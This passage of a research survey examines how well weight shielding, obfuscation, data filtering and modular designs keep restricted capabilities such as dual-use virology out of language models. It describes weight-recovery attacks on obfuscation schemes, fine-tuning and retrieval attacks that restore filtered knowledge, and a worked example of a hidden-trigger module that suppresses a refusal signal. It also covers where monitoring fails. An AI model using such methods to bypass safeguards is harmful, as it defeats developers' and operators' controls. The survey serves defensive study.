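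Wang and colleagues then proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a hidden vector to the columns in varying amounts. The table shows the time GPT2-XL took per input, and how accurately the attacker's copy judged whether film reviews were positive or negative:

| Protection | Time | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 23.3 s | 67.0% |
| ArrowCloak | 6.4 s | 60.2% |
| ShadowNet | 6.0 s | 95.0% |
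| TSQP | 4.4 s | 95.2% |
| Matrices on the GPU, unscrambled | 4.3 s | 95.0% |

ArrowCloak seemed to offer nearly full protection in about a quarter of the time. A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* without querying the protected model. The classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs. Wang and colleagues had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, but Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem, but had not shown that breaking ArrowCloak would solve that problem.

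Using many hidden vectors instead of one made the copies worse. With 512 vectors, in a model whose layers are 768 numbers wide, agreement on film reviews fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. But using that many vectors gives the TEE much more work, which defeats the purpose of using the GPU.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found the same weakness in five published obfuscation schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, and in a sixth that combined all their operations. The attacker's copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected weights and 62.5% for full shielding. LoRO, which takes only 1.49 times the normal running time, therefore gave very little protection against this attack.

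Zhou and colleagues' replacement scheme brought the copies down to 62.2%. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new scheme, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also looked safe against the attack it was designed to stop. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one transformer block took 903 milliseconds, with about 5 spent on the GPU's computation and the rest on scrambling, unscrambling and moving data. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off across earlier work, in which the schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, and the fast ones are insecure.

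### Two layers out of eighty

A hospital may want to run a model on its own premises and fine-tune it on patient records, while the developer wants to prevent the model from being copied. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the customer holds most of the weights in readable form and a trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the first few layers.

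Huang and colleagues simulated theft by training replacements for the hidden layers on 51,000 examples. They scored each copy as a percentage of the original's performance, averaged over a range of tests. For Llama2-70B, the results were:

| Layers in the TEE | Share of parameters | Performance of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.25% | 77.9% |
| First two layers | 2.5% | 21.9% |
| All layers | 100% | 22.8% |

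The paper's text also gives 1.25% for the first two layers, but its results table gives 2.5%, which matches two layers out of 80. Much of the remaining 22% reflects guessing on multiple-choice questions, since the copies scored almost nothing on programming, mathematics and factual recall. Neither training directly on the vectors that left the hidden layers nor using more data helped the attacker. With 500,000 examples, the copy of a seven-billion-parameter model reached 25.8%, compared with 96.9% when the TEE held only the last layer. Customers could still fine-tune the exposed layers, with results within 4% of fine-tuning the whole model.

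Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from shielding the first layers, probably because their attacker could replace those layers with ones from a closely related public model. In Huang and colleagues' study, which had a different result, the attacker had to train the missing layers from random weights. A company that fine-tunes a public model and hides its first two layers should therefore expect a result closer to Zhang and colleagues'.

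Huang and colleagues' main comparisons cover theft and customisation but not speed. Zhang and colleagues report that computation in a TEE is about 30 times slower than on a GPU. At that rate, shielding two of 80 layers would make each token take about 1.7 times as long, plus the time to move data. The two layers would also need about 3.5 GB of protected memory, too much for many small devices. The developer could keep the layers on its own server instead, but the first layers process the hospital's text, so the hospital would have to send that text off its premises.

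### Usefulness and restricted knowledge

The first layers are worth shielding because every later layer depends on them. Huang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network with infinitely many attention layers and no MLPs, if an attacker replaces one sufficiently early layer with an imperfect copy, the final vectors for all the tokens become multiples of a single vector. The network can then hardly distinguish the tokens. Replacing a later layer need not have this effect.

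The best layers to hide varied between models. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth worked well. In Phi-2, a smaller model, only hiding the first pair of layers worked well. In the much smaller OPT-350M, hiding the middle layers gave the most protection.

None of these methods locates restricted knowledge. Without its first two layers, Llama2-70B loses reading comprehension and arithmetic along with anything it knows about virology. Hiding those layers protects the model from theft, but it can't give one customer only general abilities and another customer virology as well. For that, the TEE should hold the weights that learned the restricted material, and the developer can identify those weights only if training kept them separate. TEESlice's private slices meet this condition, as would a LoRA adapter or a FlexOlmo expert trained on one security domain. A GRAM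 module would meet it only in part, because at the recommended settings restricted text also changes the core.

The separation also protects individual training records. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, an attacker could tell 81% of the time whether an image had been in the training data when the TEE held only the last layer. With private slices, the attacker did no better than guessing, at 50%.

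### When the GPU is protected too

Partitioning is a workaround for unprotected GPUs, and it is becoming less necessary in data centres. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, which extends the protected area to the GPU, so a whole model can run inside it. Zhou and colleagues exclude these chips from their study for that reason. Without such hardware, a cloud provider's administrators can read a model's weights from memory, a threat that *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes. The same protection can cover customers' prompts, the subject of *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026).

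Liu and colleagues note that mature support is still mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips, which leaves out most laptops and phones. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff on phones, where keeping the weights in protected memory is fast but prevents that memory from being used for other things. *ASGARD* describes how to extend the TEE on existing Arm chips to their built-in accelerators with almost no loss of speed. If designs like this spread, developers could stop scrambling weights on those devices too.

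The program inside the TEE still has to check each user's credentials before it runs the virology module, because a protected GPU doesn't control who may use which module. Without that check, everyone at the customer's site could query the module, even though none of them could copy it.

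## What still gets across the boundary?

Someone without clearance may still get the virology capability even if the operator checks every credential correctly and keeps the virology module off. A person who has the rest of the model's weights can train the capability back in. A search tool can fetch the facts, or the model can work them out from material it was allowed to learn. A server that handles many users at once can also leak information from one request into another.

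### Relearning with more text

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against an attacker with half a million tokens of restricted text. In 2025, EleutherAI had tested a larger attack on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens of text filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. EleutherAI fine-tuned these models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, in two passes totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The GRAM attacker could reuse its sample up to 200 times, which would bring the total text processed to about a third of EleutherAI's. But EleutherAI's attacker had roughly 300 times as much distinct text to learn from.

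The filtered models still resisted at the end, and EleutherAI reports that they did so for more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge either, which matters to anyone who wants to customise an open model. EleutherAI doesn't consider 300 million tokens a large amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more. It expects obtaining suitable text to be harder than running more steps. Its collection and the matching test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

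Later results are less reassuring. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their normal share of a seven-billion-parameter model's training text. Only 18% of the Rust functions the model wrote compiled, against 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of the model's original training, the gap had narrowed to 37% against 41%. Rust makes up about 0.2% of unfiltered text, so an attacker who trained on Rust alone would presumably need far less text.

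In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance at every size up to three billion parameters, for less than $80 of computing time. They also estimate that reversing EleutherAI's filter would cost under $100. That estimate assumes 305 million tokens are enough for recovery, but EleutherAI reports that its models were still resistant to fine-tuning at that point.

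| Withheld subject | Parameters | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology (EleutherAI) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Still resisted, on exam questions |
| Medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers |
| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting sequences |
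| Rust (Marosi and Antal) | 7 billion | 13% of the original training | Nearly matched the unfiltered model at code that compiles |

The first two rows show opposite results, and the amount of text differs between them by a factor of 3,000. Much of the difference in results probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, but answering an exam question requires a particular fact.

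Glarou and Jaggi also show that a developer can increase the amount of text a model needs to catch up. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but its answers on biology were slightly worse. Two million tokens is still only about as much text as a few hundred research papers.

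Researchers disagree about whether larger models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining text as a share of their pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The shares aren't comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text and Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. In the protein models, larger versions learned faster at each step but had further to catch up.

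Later in a single training run, models needed less text to learn facts that had been withheld. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from two seven-billion-parameter models and restored them at different points in training. At the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the text that a new model would need. The other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. A core's safety margin may therefore be much smaller in the next version than in the version where it was measured.

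The chess experiments bear more directly on modules. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn them as models that had learned the skill and then had it removed, which favours isolation during training over unlearning. But very small models that had trained on 3% of the replies needed only a quarter as much further training as models that had trained on none. GRAM's recommended settings let a large share of restricted batches update the core. A bigger attack might therefore reveal a difference between GRAM and true filtering, even though the half-million-token test showed none.

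*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes EleutherAI's tamper-resistance result and proves that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly.

All of these attacks require updating the weights. A hosted service can prevent them by not offering fine-tuning, or it can offer fine-tuning and screen the training text, but nobody can prevent them on a downloaded copy.

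### Facts supplied in the prompt

If the missing material fits in the prompt, a user can supply it there without changing any weights. EleutherAI had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Its filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The questions were meant to be easy for any layperson who had the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can answer simple questions from a text on the subject. Combining 20 papers into a working plan would be a much harder test.

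A developer can suppress a model's ability to recall facts while keeping its ability to read them from a supplied passage. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text with identifying details removed, so that they memorise very little. A three-billion-parameter version answered 3.8% of one set of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary model. When these models answered from a supplied passage, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than ordinary models' confidence did. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a relevant passage greatly improved accuracy at every model size tested, with smaller models gaining more.

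This can be useful for a hosted service. EleutherAI suggests that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that only trusted users' requests may search. Ordinary database permissions would then serve the same purpose as a restricted module, though retrieval is limited when a task requires knowledge of a whole field rather than a few passages.

It also means access through the search tool must be restricted as carefully as access to the weights. Suppose the company chatbot can search every internal document under its own account. An engineer asks what Rivera earns, the payroll module stays off, and the tool copies the salary from the payroll records into the prompt. The execution log would show nothing wrong. Huang and Singh therefore require separate authorization for tools and retrieval. The search has to run with the engineer's permissions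 rather than the chatbot's.

EleutherAI points out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for public information without the model, so the model may add little. *UnUnlearning* (2024) takes a stricter view, concluding that content filters are still needed even after perfect removal, because prompts can reintroduce what training left out.

An operator could also make the model worse at reading about the subject. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters that scramble a model's activations on harmful text, and EleutherAI's models with these adapters resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. The operator could in principle run such adapters only for users without clearance. None of the defences EleutherAI tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

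### Working out what was withheld

Permitted documents can imply a restricted fact. Suppose the engineering wiki lists a three-person team's total salaries as 250,000 a year and two members' salaries as 80,000 and 86,000. A model that was never given the payroll records can calculate that Rivera, the third member, earns 84,000. Non-interference still holds, because changing the payroll records alone would not change the answer. The mistake was putting those figures in the wiki. With virology, there may be no single document that should have been restricted, because the hints may be spread across thousands of textbooks and papers that everyone is entitled to use.

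Models can make some inferences of this kind without seeing the hints together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were much less able to combine two facts from training into a third. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reported that GPT-4o could infer which of several fictitious chatbots had produced a text, using descriptions it had learned earlier, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. These models are now old, and stronger ones will probably infer more.

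How much a model can reconstruct depends on how closely the missing skill resembles what remains. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check of a new game, the models' top-ranked legal reply was the move actually played 65% to 68% of the time, almost as often as for models trained on all games (68% to 71%). The models trained without checks mainly lacked the rule that a player must answer a check. A related model that had read games with checks, but never trained on the replies, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

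The result was different for a molecular notation in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model never trained to predict these digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps on the missing examples raised this to 0.36. General chess skill had supplied most of what a player needs when in check, but nothing else in the molecular notation taught the model to write the digit.

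Permitted data helped the protein models too. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. When predicting sequences, however, the models depended heavily on data from each viral family. Maiwald and colleagues regard this as encouraging for anyone who controls access to such data.

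Commenters under the online post by Roland and colleagues discuss whether GRAM will still be useful once models can learn continually and rederive whatever they lack. The reply is that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods remain useful. If a model has to work out virology from a very long prompt, the developer of a hosted model can monitor that prompt and step in before the model answers. The user also has to pay for processing millions of tokens that a model with the module wouldn't need.

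Monitoring prompts works well for knowledge that arrives through the prompt, but less well for inferences made during training, which leave no prompt to monitor. *Out-of-Context Abduction* notes that simple classifiers can catch some reasoning in the prompt, but current methods have much more trouble detecting reasoning inside the network. Continual learning could also let knowledge across the boundary. A model that updates its core from users' conversations could learn virology from a cleared user and then make it available to everyone. The operator would have to label and route those updates as carefully as the original training data.

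### Users who share a server

Tiwari and colleagues' definition of non-interference compares two training sets and doesn't cover other users' simultaneous requests. A busy server processes many requests together in one batch. For full separation, an engineer's answer should also stay the same whatever a payroll clerk sends in the same batch.

Permissions can go wrong if the server applies them to a whole batch. Huang and Singh avoid this by giving each row its own permission and labelling caches by policy. Eight of their 64 scenarios tested mixed batches and another eight tested caches. These scenarios check that the safeguards work as written, but they don't rule out one user learning something about another.

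Response times could leak information across the boundary. If two users' requests begin with the same words, the server can reuse stored results and answer the second request sooner. The faster response can reveal that somebody has already sent those words. Labelling caches by policy prevents this between users with different clearances, but two users with the same clearance could still learn about each other's requests. A separate cache for each request or user prevents that as well, but the server has to repeat computation.

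In mixture-of-experts models, requests in the same batch can also share each expert's capacity. Some systems limit how many tokens in a batch each expert will process, so that a busy expert doesn't delay the rest. Suppose the limit is four, and a colleague's request has taken three of the handbook expert's places. If two of the engineer's tokens are routed to that expert, one of them has to skip it or go to a different expert. The engineer's answer now depends on the colleague's request, although both used only permitted experts. Operators can avoid this by removing the limit or by batching each clearance separately, which uses the hardware less efficiently. GRAM doesn't have this problem because it has no router, and every token passes through every active module.

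### What an untrusted module can do

In a system such as FlexOlmo, the danger can come from a module as well as from users, because each data owner trains an expert privately and the coordinator never sees the data. A malicious owner could train an expert that behaves normally except when a particular phrase appears.

All modules in a transformer add their outputs to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the total, so a transformer has no equivalent of the memory protection that keeps programs apart in an operating system.

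Suppose one number in the stream represents how dangerous a request looks, and a later layer triggers a refusal if it exceeds 2. The core adds 3 for a dangerous request. An untrusted module adds −2, leaving 1, and the model answers. The later layer receives the same value it would get if the core alone had processed a harmless request. The module hasn't altered any of the core's weights, so their checksum is still correct.

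In GRAM, each active module receives the same input as the core MLP and adds its output at full strength, so it could learn to cancel part of the core's output. FlexOlmo multiplies each expert's output by a router weight between 0 and 1, but this doesn't limit the size of the output itself. An expert with a weight of 0.1 and an output of 30 still contributes 3. Attention layers can then copy the effect to later tokens.

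A small module can have a large influence. The private experts that Huang and Singh added to Qwen3-30B-A3B raised success on new tool-use tasks by 21 points, with only about 0.5% as many parameters as the model. A hostile module of that size might change behaviour just as much.

The most dependable defence is to leave an untrusted module off, which protects in both directions because a module that doesn't run can't affect the answer. When the module has to run, an operator can cap the size of its output, although a small change in the right direction may be enough to alter the answer. Comparing answers with and without the module can reveal general damage but will probably miss damage that appears only with a rare trigger phrase. The firmer boundary is outside the network, where separate software can control whether the model may send an email or open a file. OpenSSH's privileged monitor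 plays a similar role.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can verify whether a module ran. Huang and Singh turned their model's private experts on, then off, then on again. The outputs after the experts were turned back on exactly matched those from before they were turned off, so turning them off had left no lasting change. The experts also have separate counters, which matter because a log written by the router alone would repeat any mistake the router made.

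Weight fingerprints, which are checksums of the parameters, can show that training changed only the module, but they don't show what the core had learned before the first fingerprint was taken. If a module comes from outside, a matching fingerprint confirms that it is the file the owner sent, but that file could still be poisoned.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The module did not run | Routing logs and independent counters | Whether the server and its records are honest |
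| Training left the core unchanged | Fingerprints before and after | What the core already contained |
| The module is the approved one | Its fingerprint | Whether it has a hidden trigger |
| The rest of the model lacks the capability | Test questions and attempts at elicitation | Every question and attack that nobody tried |

Only the last claim in the table depends on sampling the model's abilities. EleutherAI notes that its attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attack could recover. Ordinary test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. On the standard hazardous-biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. EleutherAI therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

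A low score is also a poor guide to how easily the capability would return. Marosi and Antal compared 207 training runs that started from models scoring near the bottom on a withheld skill. The starting score correctly predicted which of two models would relearn more easily in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a model of the same size and general progress performed when trained with the missing data was right in 85%. Such a reference model normally requires another training run. GRAM's operator might be able to use the same model with its module on instead, though an auditor would first have to check that this predicts relearning equally well.

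An audit of whether knowledge is absent from the core should report the questions used, the amount of fine-tuning tried and the exact version of the core tested. The version matters because relearning can take much less fine-tuning as the core's training continues.
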